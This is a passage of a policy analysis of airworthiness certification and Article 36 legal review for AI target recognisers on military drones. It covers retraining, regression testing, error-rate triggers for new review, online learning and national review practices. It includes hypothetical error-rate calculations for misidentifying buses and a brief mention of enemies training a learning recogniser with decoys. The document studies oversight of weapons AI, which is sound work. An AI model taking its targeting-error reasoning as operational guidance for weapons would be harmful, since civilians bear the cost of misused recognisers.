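| The aircraft approaches from an angle at which nobody tested the recogniser | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| A correct label reaches another aircraft too late | No | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | No |

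These are judgements about what each body must look for, and a careful reviewer may go further. A missed launcher is mainly a matter for operational testers. The last two mistakes are harder to catch because each component may work as its own file describes.

Suppose that engineers tested the recogniser on images from level flight at 3,000 metres, where it wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian lorries. The manoeuvring network has learned in a simulator to approach low, behind hills, because the aircraft survives longer that way. This changes the images the recogniser receives. They now show lorries from the side and partly behind trees, and the recogniser wrongly flags 6 per cent of the lorries. The airworthiness authority finds the low approach safe. The lawyer has a genuine test report, but its 1 per cent figure comes from level flight at 3,000 metres.

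In the late label example, an unarmed drone correctly identifies a military truck and sends its position to an armed aircraft, whose missile arrives 90 seconds later. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck has moved 1.5 kilometres by then, and a bus may be where it was. The drone is airworthy and not covered by Directive 3000.09, and the missile may have passed its own legal review years ago. A lawyer who reviewed the drone and the missile separately would have no reason to ask about the delay between the identification and the missile's arrival.

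Tests of complete missions could reveal both problems if testers fly the two networks together, include the second aircraft and count the mistaken attacks. The American testing rules are broad enough to allow such tests for a semi-autonomous weapon, but someone has to request them. On an aircraft whose operator selects every target, the request would have to come from the legal reviewer or the service's own testers.

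## What happens when the model is retrained after fielding?

Even a good test of complete missions covers only the software versions that flew in it. Suppose both reviews approve the example aircraft and, a few months into a war, the enemy starts insulating its trucks' exhausts. The trucks look cooler in infrared images, the recogniser misses many of them, and engineers retrain it with new images. Somebody then has to decide whether the old approvals cover the new version.

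### Major and minor changes

Aviation authorities classify changes to an approved design by how much they affect airworthiness. Under EASA's civil rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Any other change is major. A manufacturer with an approved design organisation can usually approve minor changes itself, but a major change normally needs the authority's approval. If a change is so extensive that the authority has to investigate practically the whole design again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. Europe's military authorities have written harmonised requirements, the EMARs, which follow the same scheme in states that adopt them.

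EASA's guidance adds that a change to level A or B software, whose failure could have serious effects, is major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. The exception suits a change such as moving a time limit from two seconds to three when engineers have already tested it from one to five. It should not apply to retraining a neural network, although a developer might try to use it because retraining changes only parameters. All the weights may lie between −1 and 1 both before and after retraining, but nobody has verified the network for every combination of weights in that range, and nearly all of those combinations would produce nonsense.

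With ordinary software, engineers can also limit how much they retest after a change. If they raise the height in Section 2's low-flight rule from 200 to 220 metres, they can trace which code and tests depend on that number. They cannot limit retesting this way after retraining a network, because the training program may adjust every weight.

A toy recogniser with two weights shows the difficulty. It multiplies the heat of a vehicle's exhaust, on a scale from 0 to 5, by one weight and the vehicle's length in metres by the other, then adds the results. If the total is at least 10, it labels the vehicle a military truck. Retraining changes the weights from 2 for heat and 0.5 for length to 1 for both.

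| Vehicle | Heat | Length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 3 | 9 m | 10.5, military | 12, military |
| Military truck with insulated exhaust | 1.5 | 9 m | 7.5, missed | 10.5, military |
| Car | 1.5 | 4 m | 5, civilian | 5.5, civilian |
| Bus | 1.5 | 12 m | 9, civilian | 13.5, military |

Retraining has corrected the mistake with insulated trucks and created a new one with buses, though the specification and the code are unchanged. In this example, the cause is visible in the weights, which now favour long vehicles, but engineers could not read it from the weights of a real recogniser.

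The scheme will not catch this mistake if the recogniser is at development assurance level E, because any change at that level counts as minor, no matter how many labels it alters.

The manoeuvring component has the opposite problem, because each retraining is a major change that discards much of the old evidence. Twenty aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year log 500 hours a month in total. If engineers retrain the component every month, no version collects more than 500 hours. By the 3/n rule from Section 3, even a month without failures can only support a failure rate of about one in 167 hours. A separate flight-software monitor keeps its accumulated hours as long as it is unchanged, which is a good reason to leave it alone when the mission software changes.

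### Updating faster than civil aviation

De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the draft civil standard ED-324 may need adjusting to allow for more frequent military updates, each of which could require a new round of certification or qualification. If approval takes four months and the enemy changes its camouflage every two, each new model will be two changes out of date when it enters service.

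They do not specify the adjustments. An authority could reasonably let the developer reuse evidence about what retraining does not change, such as the network's architecture and its running time on the aircraft's processor. It would still need new evidence about the added training data and the model's behaviour, which are the sources of risk.

The Pentagon also wants faster updates. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is an instruction on developing, testing and updating software from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense). *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer signed it on 31 August and that it took effect on 8 September. The instruction requires the armed services to treat software as "never done", test it continuously rather than only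 at the end, and delegate decisions to the lowest practical level.

The instruction applies to aircraft and weapons. It covers all software except what the department funds as research, early technology development or prototypes, and its procedures extend to embedded systems, the computers built into equipment. Prototype software is covered once it enters acquisition or operational use. Under the instruction, the preferred purchasing route is the software acquisition pathway, which programmes can use for weapon systems, according to *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU).

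Several of its rules would help with retraining. For every AI-enabled capability, the service must set measurable performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. Software security requirements must address how to recover from a failure, including by returning to an earlier version. Developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The department evidently wrote that rule for code-writing tools, and it is unclear whether new weights count as such a change.

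The instruction's policy and procedures do not mention airworthiness approval or the legal review of weapons, so both are still required and the instruction does not speed up either one. A software team could retrain the recogniser and meet every benchmark by the next morning, before any airworthiness engineer or lawyer had seen the update. The benchmarks may not help the lawyer much, because the Department of War does not require a separate error rate for each kind of civilian vehicle.

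### When does a modified weapon become new?

No treaty provision defines how much an old weapon must change to become "new" under Article 36. Buchan argues that the change must be material, which depends on the facts of each case. Software that passively defends a state's networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but an AI-enabled drone does not need one merely because a redesign makes it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan therefore rejects the view that AI-enabled weapons need continuous review.

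The drone case is less simple than he suggests. A drone that burns less fuel can fly farther, perhaps from an empty coast to a town that the original reviewer never had to consider. Whether the change is material then depends on whether the force uses the extra range.

Britain set a lower threshold in 2016. In a statement that Buchan quotes, the Ministry of Defence said that "any change" in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. Engineers retrain a model to change its capability, so on a literal reading the statement covers every retraining. Buchan cites it in support of his own test, but the sentence he quotes does not limit review to "material" changes. The ICRC guide, which he also cites, is ambiguous. It counts a weapon as new if a modification "alters its function", but it also includes any weapon that has passed a review and "is subsequently modified", without setting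 a minimum size for the modification.

The British statement usefully covers changes in how a weapon is used, even when its software stays the same. According to Tan, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack mission by themselves, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to strike. If a force dropped that requirement, the weights in the drone's software would not change, but far more would depend on whether its labels were right. Buchan would probably consider this change material as well, since it resembles his example of the network software. He adds that a state must carry out a new review when its legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same.

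Australia goes further than Britain. Its 2024 guide, as Buchan quotes it, extends the review of an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Buchan cites Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders for a similar view. The best argument for reviewing across the life cycle is that a lawyer who waits for a material change depends on somebody else to notice it, and the toy recogniser shows that engineers may not know they have made one.

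Buchan's reading fits the text of Article 36 better. The article lists the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a new weapon, but not its use, and the word "new" would mean little if every weapon always counted as new. Continuous review could also divert lawyers from the changes that matter. But Buchan does not explain how a state could tell which changes are material without checking all of them.

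A state can satisfy both sides by having engineers measure every new version and the lawyer review it again only when a result crosses an agreed limit. A change would count as material if it could alter the lawyer's conclusion or the conditions attached to it. Under that definition, a small rise in one error rate may be material even if a large change in the weights is not.

### The American rule on retesting

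The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon changed after its initial operational testing be verified and tested again to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. Engineers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the changed software, and automate them where feasible. They must also look for new operating states, such as a mode in which the weapon searches without a link to its operator, and test each one further. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as one possible cause of a change that requires retesting.

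The rule has no exception for small changes, so it covers a retrained recogniser even if an operator selects every target. But the required tests could miss new errors, because retraining does not change the recogniser's operating states and a programme office might not regard the error rate for buses as a critical safety feature. The directive requires a new senior review only when a modified autonomous weapon differs substantially from the approved one, for example in its algorithms or intended targets.

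### A better model that is worse for buses

Suppose the retrained recogniser detects more military vehicles and wrongly flags fewer civilian lorries, but wrongly flags 4 per cent of buses, up from 1 per cent. The test set contains 2,000 military vehicles, 7,900 civilian lorries and 100 buses. The last two rows of the table apply the error rates to a month in which the aircraft flies over 10,000 civilian lorries and 2,000 buses, with one person in each lorry and 40 in each bus.

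| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles detected | 95% | 97% |
| Civilian lorries wrongly flagged | 2% | 1% |
| Buses wrongly flagged | 1% | 4% |
| Overall accuracy on the test set | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged in a month | 220 | 180 |
| People in those vehicles | 1,000 | 3,300 |

Overall accuracy improves and total false alarms fall, but the wrongly flagged vehicles hold more than three times as many people. Testing against the accuracy requirement for the hypothetical Airbus recogniser would probably not reveal this, because buses are not targets and so are not scored separately.

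Even a tester who looks at the buses separately may miss the change. At the old rate, about one of the 100 buses in the test set would cause a false alarm, so a result of one or none would look normal. If the true rate is now 4 per cent, the chance of such a result is:

0.96¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹⁹ ≈ 0.017 + 0.070 = 0.087

A fourfold rise in false alarms would therefore look like no rise about 9 per cent of the time. Rejecting every model that flags two or more buses would also mean rejecting an unchanged model about a quarter of the time. The next table compares three rules for stopping an update.

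| Buses in the test | Stop the update at | Chance of catching a rise to 4% | Chance of stopping a model still at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 false alarms | 91% | 26% |
| 100 | 3 false alarms | 77% | 8% |
| 500 | 11 false alarms | 99% | 1% |

With 100 buses, the tester has to choose between missing harmful updates and blocking harmless ones. Both mistakes become rare with 500 images, provided that they show different buses. A force that has collected thousands of images of insulated trucks should be able to collect 500 of buses.

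### What should trigger a new legal review?

The example suggests what engineers should measure after each retraining. For each kind of civilian vehicle k, they need the share f that the recogniser wrongly flags, the number n that the force expects to fly over, and the number of people c in each. The expected number of people in wrongly flagged vehicles is then:

R = Σ nₖ × fₖ × cₖ

This figure rose from 1,000 to 3,300, which is a warning that the facts behind the original legal review have changed. The figure does not measure expected deaths, since an operator may reject the label, and it cannot establish whether an attack is proportionate.

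R should not be the only trigger, because it is a total, and a large improvement for lorries could hide a serious decline for a rare vehicle. If the recogniser started to flag every ambulance, R might hardly change. The reviewer therefore also needs a limit for each kind of vehicle and for important combinations, such as buses at night. Any result over a limit would require the lawyer to review the model again.

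Engineers should compare each version with the last one the lawyer reviewed, as well as with the one before it. If eight updates each raise the rate of false alarms on buses by half a percentage point, the rate climbs from 1 to 5 per cent, even though each increase looks small.

Setting separate limits for each kind of vehicle also produces false warnings. If there are 20 kinds of vehicle, and the test for each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a harmless update, about 18 per cent of harmless updates would fail at least one test. Repeating the failed test once with new images is more sensible than loosening all the limits.

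The trigger also has to cover changes in traffic. A new bus service along the supply route, for example, raises n and therefore R even if nobody retrains the model.

### Remedies

An authority or a legal reviewer could control updates in several ways, which differ mainly in how early they would catch the error with buses.

| Remedy | When it would catch the error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change limits approved in advance | Before release, if the limits include buses | Reviewers must foresee which vehicles matter |
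| Fixed regression set for each class | Before release, if it contains enough buses | Engineers may gradually tune the model to images they reuse |
| In-service monitoring | After days or weeks of flying | Somebody must find out what each vehicle really was |
| Rollback to the old version | Never, though it limits the damage once somebody notices | The old version still misses insulated trucks |
| Expiry date on the approval | At the next renewal | The approval may lapse in the middle of a campaign |

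Approving changes in advance is the only one of these options that makes updates faster. The reviewers agree beforehand what engineers may alter, which tests they must run and what results they must achieve. For the recogniser, they might allow new weights but not a new sensor or a new list of targets, and permit no more than ten false alarms on 500 new images of buses. An update that stayed within all these limits could enter service the same day. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use machine learning. They suit medicine better than weapons, however, because an enemy can respond to an update by disguising its equipment differently.

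The regression sets supply the evidence for such a plan. Running the old and new models on the same images is especially useful because engineers can examine every bus whose label changed and may find a common cause, such as a roof-mounted air conditioner. To prevent tuning to the tests, the government could add a secret test set (see Section 3) and regularly replace part of it.

Monitoring can take weeks. An aircraft that sees 20 buses a day needs 25 days to see 500. Pooling the records of 25 aircraft could reduce this to a day, but only if analysts identified the vehicles correctly, including those the recogniser did not flag. It is safer to run the new model alongside the old one for a while and show the operator only the old model's labels, so that a wrong label from the new model cannot lead to an attack on a bus. Analysts then study the cases where the two models disagree.

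Rollback is quick because the authority has already approved the old configuration, but only if the surrounding software has not changed since. If engineers have also updated the program that displays the recogniser's labels, for example, the old model and the new display may never have been tested together.

Expiry dates are crude, but they are the only remedy in the table that works even if everyone forgets about the problem. The US Air Force already puts time limits on its Military Flight Releases. A legal reviewer could likewise limit how long the approval of a learned component lasts, and let a senior commander extend it briefly in an emergency, provided the tests are done afterward.

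For the recogniser, the best approach is probably to set limits in advance, back them with large test sets for each class, and run the retrained model silently before release whenever there is time. Monitoring and expiry dates would then deal with unforeseen mistakes. This costs money and slows the first approval, but it saves time on every later one.

### Online learning

With online learning, engineers have no finished version of the model to test before a flight. The draft ED-324 does not cover online learning, but De Cacqueray and colleagues mention it as a possible way to keep up with new threats.

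Lawyers make the more basic objection that if a weapon will learn new behaviour after its Article 36 review, the reviewer has to judge a system that does not yet exist. A review after the weapon has learned the behaviour may come too late, because the force may already have used it unlawfully. Buchan's warning about systems that keep learning (see Section 1) is hard to reconcile with his rejection of continuous review, because a weapon that changes every day could undergo a material change on any day, and nobody would know without checking.

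One reply is that the reviewer can assess the limits on what the weapon may learn instead of the eventual result. A weapon that learns to aim farther ahead of a moving tank does the same task more efficiently, but one that learns to fire at tanks closer to civilians than the reviewer assumed changes the legal risk. Engineers could permit the first kind of learning and block the second, so that the review covers every behaviour the weapon could learn. This is convincing for a single number such as the aiming distance, which a program can keep within a fixed range, but much less so for a recogniser, because nobody knows how to express "do not get worse at recognising buses" as a limit on millions of weights.

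Others would replace the single review with a series, each covering the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might learn before the next review. Suppose a reviewer can accept a recogniser that raises false alarms on up to 2 per cent of buses. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and learning can add at most 0.1 percentage points a day, the next review must take place within ten days. Every review would then come before the behaviour it covers, which answers the objection about timing. But the schedule depends on the daily maximum, and engineers have no reliable general way to guarantee one, because a small change in the weights can alter many labels at once. Vestner and Rossi describe growing support for checking such systems while they run, with developers reporting to regulators. That would reveal problems sooner, but some only after they had occurred.

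A stronger safeguard is to keep the reviewed model frozen and add a second model that learns. The aircraft treats a vehicle as military only if both models agree. If the frozen model wrongly flags 1 per cent of buses, the pair cannot flag more than that in the same conditions, whatever the second model learns. The drawback is that the second model can only make the aircraft more cautious. If the frozen model misses an insulated truck, the pair will miss it too.

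Each aircraft in combat learns from what it happens to see, so a fleet of twenty may soon contain twenty different recognisers, and testing one reveals little about the others. An enemy might also repeatedly drive decoys past an aircraft to train its recogniser to ignore real tanks or, worse, to treat a common civilian vehicle as a threat.

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that kept changing would need testing after every change. That is practically impossible during a mission unless earlier tests had covered the full range of what the weapon could learn. A force can get much of the benefit of learning during a mission by recording its aircraft's sensor data, retraining one shared model on the ground overnight and testing it before the next flight. Learning during the mission would then be worth the extra risk only where a delay of a few hours would lose the battle.

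## How does practice differ between countries?

Whether a retrained recogniser gets a new legal review depends partly on which country owns the aircraft. Switzerland requires a new review when a modification alters a weapon's performance or intended use, and engineers retrain a recogniser to alter its performance. Most states with a treaty duty to review weapons have never shown outsiders that they do so.

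### Who reviews weapons?

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires them to review new weapons. Buchan's figure for how many comply still comes from a 2019 article in The Strategist, which said that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. Even if all of these were parties, they would make up less than 12 per cent of the states bound by Article 36. Two of them, the United States and Israel, are not parties.

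The number has probably grown since. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, the law professor Rain Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures, France has issued instructions to guide its reviews, and several other states have updated their guidelines. These states can't simply be added to the 2019 figure, because a state that formalises a procedure may already have been reviewing weapons informally.

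All these counts depend on what governments disclose. A state that reviews every weapon but keeps the files classified looks the same from outside as one that reviews none. Jevglevskaja writes that states have implemented Article 36 poorly, which fairly describes the public record, but Buchan is right to say only that many parties "probably" fail to meet the duty.

According to Liivoja, the lack of a review procedure matters more for autonomous weapons than for simple ones. Anti-personnel mines work simply and the treaty that bans them defines them concisely, so even rudimentary legal advice at the time of purchase might be enough to identify one. Reviewing an autonomous weapon requires a close examination of what it can do and how the force will use it. An official without a procedure, testers or a budget could not find out, for example, how often the weapon's recognition software mislabels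 buses.

### Does the duty bind states outside the treaty?

Article 36 binds only states that have joined the Protocol. Other states could still have the same duty under customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

A rule of customary law is hard to prove when nearly every state has joined the treaty that contains it. If a Dutch commission reviews a missile, it may only be obeying Article 36, so its review is weak evidence of a separate custom. As more states join, fewer remain outside the treaty to provide better evidence. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes avoided the problem by treating very wide and representative membership of a treaty as evidence of both the practice and the belief that it is legally required. Buchan adds that this argument is stronger when successive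 treaties contain the same rule, but his only earlier example is the St Petersburg Declaration, which hardly contains it (see Section 1).

Buchan himself points out that many parties apparently do not carry out reviews, which undermines the claim of a general practice. He adds that the few non-parties that do carry them out do not say that custom obliges them to. The United States has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel said in 2016 that legal reviews were the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them compulsory.

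Another argument for a duty to review weapons rests on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Every state has joined the Conventions, and Article 1 obliges each "to respect and to ensure respect" for them. The ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) repeats the organisation's view that the duty to review weapons follows from this obligation. Buchan agrees, because a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it fields weapons without checking whether troops can use them lawfully.

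He also warns that this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It requires a review only before a force fields the weapon, not from the study stage onwards, and only against the law of armed conflict, not every rule that binds the state. For a learned component, the difference in timing probably matters more, because the developer may have lost the training records by then.

Buchan's narrower duty is easier to defend than a customary version of Article 36. It would change little in the United States as long as American policy requires more than that duty does. But a government can change its own policy without breaking a treaty, while a state that has joined the Protocol is bound by Article 36.

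### National systems

The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on their own answers to a questionnaire. The table shows seven of these procedures as they stood in 2017.

| State | Who reviews | Force of the finding | Notable rule on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawyers in each armed service | Legal opinion, which policy requires before acquisition | Navy and Air Force definitions leave out aircraft as launch platforms |
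| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry centre | Formal written advice | Includes weapons modified for a different use |
| Germany | Steering group led by the ministry's lawyers | Binding unless overruled | Includes objects that directly influence attack or defence |
| Netherlands | Commission chaired by the Chief of Defence; the minister decides | Binding on the armed forces | Any instrument meant to cause harm or damage |
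| Sweden | Independent delegation chosen by the government | Not legally binding | Includes police and coast guard weapons |
| Norway | Chief of Defence, with a committee for difficult cases | Committee's advice carries weight but can be set aside | Includes systems that support operational planning |
| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the defence ministry | A purchase needs a positive finding | Includes changes to performance or intended use |

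These differences in scope could decide whether anybody reviews the example aircraft's recogniser. The American service rules, which date from 2011, exclude launch platforms such as aircraft from their definition of weapons, so a lawyer who followed them literally would review the missile but not the drone. The Navy's definition does include components that a weapon needs to operate, so it would probably cover a recogniser that guides the missile but might not cover one that only informs an operator. Germany's rules would also cover a recogniser that only informs an operator, if it directly influenced the force's ability to attack. Norway's rule is the broadest, because it could cover targeting software at a headquarters with no weapon attached. Israel's 2016 statement, as Buchan quotes it, refers to "new weapons", which leaves open whether Israel reviews programs such as Lavender.

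More independent review bodies do not always have more authority. Sweden's delegation is not part of the government, but it can only advise, and an agency that dislikes its decision can appeal to the government. The Dutch commission includes the heads of policy and equipment purchasing and the Chief of Defence, whose forces want the weapons, but the armed forces must obey its opinion once the minister approves it. In New Zealand, the Director of Defence Legal Services makes a binding decision, with no appeal. Boulanin described German findings as recommendations in 2015, but Germany issued a new regulation in June 2016, and by 2017 the findings were binding unless overruled.

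For a learned component, it may matter more whether the reviewer's conditions reach the people who use the weapon. The Dutch system conveys them well. By 2017 it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and the conditions go into operating instructions or orders from the Chief of Defence. An American reviewer generally cannot impose conditions on their own authority. The lawyer may advise that the recogniser is suitable only for the supply route in Section 5, but other officials have to write that limit into the rules of engagement.

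Dutch reviewers do not usually consider a weapon's reliability, because the purchasing process already examines it. This is a weakness when they review the recogniser, because the purchasing department may be satisfied with a high average score even if the recogniser mislabels buses and endangers the people in them. The practice makes more sense for a rifle, where a jam mainly endangers the soldier holding it. The commission can still ask for the recogniser's error rates, since it considers reliability when someone supplies the data and separately addresses concerns about how a weapon selects its targets. Germany avoids the problem by requiring a statement of the weapon's reliability and any risks that remain when the force uses it as intended.

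Germany also asks whether the force could use the weapon lawfully in "a sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios", not only whether any lawful use exists. A recogniser that works only on one supply route might pass a Dutch review with conditions attached but fail the German test because it has too few lawful uses to justify buying it.

Britain puts more weight on the lawyers' own procedure. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), the reviewing centre has a qualified lawyer from each of the three services, and standard postings last three years. The experts the lawyers consult must confirm the facts before anyone signs the advice, and another lawyer at the centre then checks it. These checks should catch the mistake if a lawyer misreads a table of test results. But if an aircraft stays in service for 20 years, about seven lawyers will hold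 each post, and the last will depend on the records to learn why the first accepted a given error rate.

Hardly any of the rules in the compendium concern software that learns. Australia, which the compendium does not cover, has done more. It presented its review process to other governments in a 2018 paper that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among its meeting documents. It has since added Copeland's functional review and now reviews autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers AI at every stage of its life cycle.

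Defence Connect's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* reports that this policy commits Australia to reviewing all weapons and means of warfare, which can include AI. Each AI capability has an accountable officer, and the force must document the handover when that officer changes, for example as the capability enters service. A reviewer could then find out who is accountable for the recogniser's fifth version, but that officer's signature would not show how well the version works.

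### What outsiders can read

Until 2019 the Netherlands did not publish its commission's opinions. Officials considered them sensitive, though they were not formally confidential. That year the commission advised the minister to review all its old opinions for possible release. Almost all have been public since 2020, some with passages removed, as Hans Boddens Hosang, the commission's secretary, explains in an article for the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). A 2022 Dutch law now makes government information public by default.

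The commission can withhold information to protect national security, relations with other states or a manufacturer's commercial interests. Boddens Hosang recommends first checking whether the military or the manufacturer has already published the information, because press releases and trade magazines describe much military equipment. Secret details can go into a classified annex.

This method suits a missile better than a recogniser. A missile's range is often public, and the reviewer can discuss its warhead without revealing where the force will use it. The most useful figures for a recogniser are its error rates by type of vehicle, terrain and weather, which an enemy could use to decide when to move and how to disguise a truck. A published opinion might therefore leave the rates to the annex but describe the method of testing, the conditions of approval and the kinds of civilian vehicle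 included, so that outsiders could at least check whether the tests covered buses, for example.

Other states are less open about their reviews. Sweden's review delegation reports to the government every year, and people can request its unclassified documents. New Zealand's records may be available under its official information law. Belgium's records are unclassified, but only officials who need them can read them. American reviews are classified because they contain company data and military secrets, although the Pentagon can give a foreign buyer some information from them.

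### Japan's guideline for learned components

Japan has written a procedure specifically for machine learning. On 6 June 2025, Defense Minister Nakatani announced a guideline for using AI responsibly in the research and development of defence equipment (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). He said Japan intended to use AI because of new ways of warfare and a rapidly declining population.

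The Japanese text, Japan's Ministry of Defense's *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, divides the process into three steps:

1. Officials classify the project. If the AI's output does not affect a destructive function within the system, the project is low-risk, and the project team checks itself.
2. All other projects go to a legal and policy review before they start. The panel must include legal specialists. It asks whether the planned system could distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid disproportionate attacks and allow precautions, and whether humans would stay in command. If the answer is no, the project ends.
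3. Projects that pass are high-risk, and the ministry's own AI specialists review them at several points, such as before design approval, before testing and before operation.

The specialists check seven requirements, including human control, limits on bias, a record of the data and algorithms, varied tests of reliability, and safety mechanisms. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), an official English summary from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists AI for uncrewed aircraft among the ministry's projects, with work planned until fiscal year 2027.

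The guideline combines legal and engineering questions in one process, which neither of the two traditional reviews does. However, the lawyers have to decide before the project starts, when there is no trained model and nobody can know how many lorries it will mislabel. The specialists see the test results later, and one of their seven requirements is compliance with the law, but their panel does not have to include a lawyer. A simple improvement would be to send the results back to the legal panel before the system enters operation.

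The classification also has almost the same gap that Section 7 found in the American senior review. If the recogniser flies on an unarmed drone and sends its labels to another aircraft, its output does not affect a destructive function in its own system. The project could therefore count as low-risk and have only a self-check, even if the labels led to an attack.

Retraining is another weak point. A note in the annex mentions a check on the effects of retraining during operational use, but the published list of checks contains no such item. Developers need only say whether they have considered using operationally representative data throughout research and development. Units take over managing risk after trial use. The ministry calls the guideline a living document, so it could easily restore the missing check.

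Japan's guideline applies only to research and development. As a party to the Protocol, Japan also has a duty to review weapons it buys or fields, and the guideline's limited scope does not show that it fails to do so.

Japan's ban on lethal weapons that operate entirely without human involvement is a policy, which the ministry may revise as international views develop. The guideline notes that Britain and France also oppose developing such weapons, and that a French military ethics committee issued an opinion on them in 2021. A French or Japanese reviewer may therefore reject a weapon that an American reviewer could send to the senior officials for approval, even if all three interpret the law of armed conflict the same way.

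### South Korea, India, Turkey, China and Russia

South Korea, China and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them, but India and Turkey are not parties. All five develop uncrewed military aircraft, but none appears in the SIPRI compendium. The compendium describes only nine states, so their absence is weak evidence of their practice.

A state may have a developed system for checking that a drone flies safely whether or not it has accepted the Protocol's duty to review the drone's weapons. India has a Centre for Military Airworthiness and Certification within its defence research organisation, and South Korea has a statute on certifying the flight safety of military aircraft.

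### Buying an aircraft from another state

Airworthiness authorities can formally accept one another's work, so they do not have to repeat every test. In Europe the EMARs (see Section 8) make this easier, because the states that have adopted them work from similar rules. Under the European recognition process, one authority answers a standard set of questions about its powers, rules and staff. A second authority assesses the answers and decides which of the first one's approvals to rely on, and within what limits.

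Recognizing another country's certification is harder for a neural network, because authorities have not agreed on what counts as adequate evidence. Recognition also cannot transfer one state's tolerance for risk to another. If an American approval depends on an official accepting a high risk, a British authority could reasonably use the American test results without accepting that decision.

States have no comparable system for recognizing each other's legal reviews. Each buyer must still do its own (see Section 6), although Boddens Hosang points out that it can use another state's published findings to guide its research. The United States requires separate reviews even within its own forces. If the Air Force wants to buy a missile that the Navy has already reviewed, it must do its own review, though the lawyers often share their work.

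Suppose the Netherlands bought Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, with the recogniser from the example aircraft on board. The sale and the recogniser are imaginary.

Australia models its military airworthiness rules on the EMARs, so a Dutch authority would find the paperwork familiar. If it recognised the Australian authority's approval, it could concentrate on what was different about the Dutch aircraft, such as a new radio. It would still have to work out the danger to people on the ground again. With the crash rate and wreckage area from Section 2, the results are:

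| Where the aircraft flies | People per square kilometre | Chance of a death on the ground over one aircraft's life | Risk on the American scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote test range | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | Medium |
| Area with roughly the average Dutch population density | 500 | 0.0025 | High |

The aircraft is equally reliable in both places, but the chance of killing someone is 5,000 times as high in the second. The Dutch authority can therefore reuse the evidence for the crash rate, but not the conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

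For the legal review, the Dutch service that wanted the aircraft would send a request to the commission. The commission never accepts a manufacturer's assurance alone as enough to show that a weapon is lawful. It can give weight to an Australian government assessment if Australia is willing to explain its reasons, or if the Netherlands has had good experience with Australian reviews. It may also consider how the weapon has performed in Australian service. Belgium also lets its reviewers use other states' test results.

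This evidence has the same limits as the crash rate. Australia might tell the Dutch what proportion of buses the recogniser wrongly flags. That figure would be useful if the Dutch bought the same version and expected to see similar buses in similar light, but the commission would still need its own estimate of civilian traffic (see Section 6). If most of the Australian images showed dry, open country, the commission should also ask for tests over wet roads and under low cloud.

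The two states may also have different legal duties. Norway's reviewers examine, as far as possible, whether an ally's different treaties or interpretations could cause problems in joint operations. A Norwegian research institute must tell the ministry when it joins an international development project that might have legal implications, so the question can come up before the aircraft is built.

Legal review is less straightforward for a borrowed aircraft than for a purchased one. American policy requires a review when the Pentagon intends to procure or acquire a weapon. It is debatable whether operating with an ally's drone, as an American unit did with the MQ-28 at Valiant Shield, amounts to acquiring it. This hardly matters in an exercise without live attacks, but it would in a war. In Belgium, if troops urgently need another state's weapons or ammunition and the review commission cannot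 meet in time, legal advisers can assess whether any uses would be unlawful.

The two paths would separate further after the first update. If Boeing retrained the recogniser for every customer, the Australian authority could approve any change that affected flight safety, and the Dutch authority could accept that approval, but the Dutch commission would need to find out about the change for itself. The commission can require a fresh review after a set period, which would at least limit how long an old opinion stayed in force. If the Dutch instead retrained the recogniser with their own images, the Australian results would no longer apply to the Dutch version. Three owners who each retrained monthly would produce 36 versions a year, and none could assume that another's tests applied to its own aircraft.

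### Where the gaps are

The table lists some of the stronger national rules alongside the remaining gaps. Most entries concern legal review, where practice varies more visibly than in certification.

| Subject | A stronger rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | New Zealand bars any weapon that fails its review | Fewer than 20 countries were known to review weapons in 2019 |
| Scope | Norway assesses systems that support operational planning | Japan may treat a recogniser on an unarmed drone as low-risk |
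| Timing | Germany can review a complex weapon in phases | Japan's legal panel decides before a trained model exists |
| Independence | Sweden's delegation is outside the government | Its decisions do not bind |
| Publicity | The Netherlands publishes its opinions where possible | American reviews are classified |
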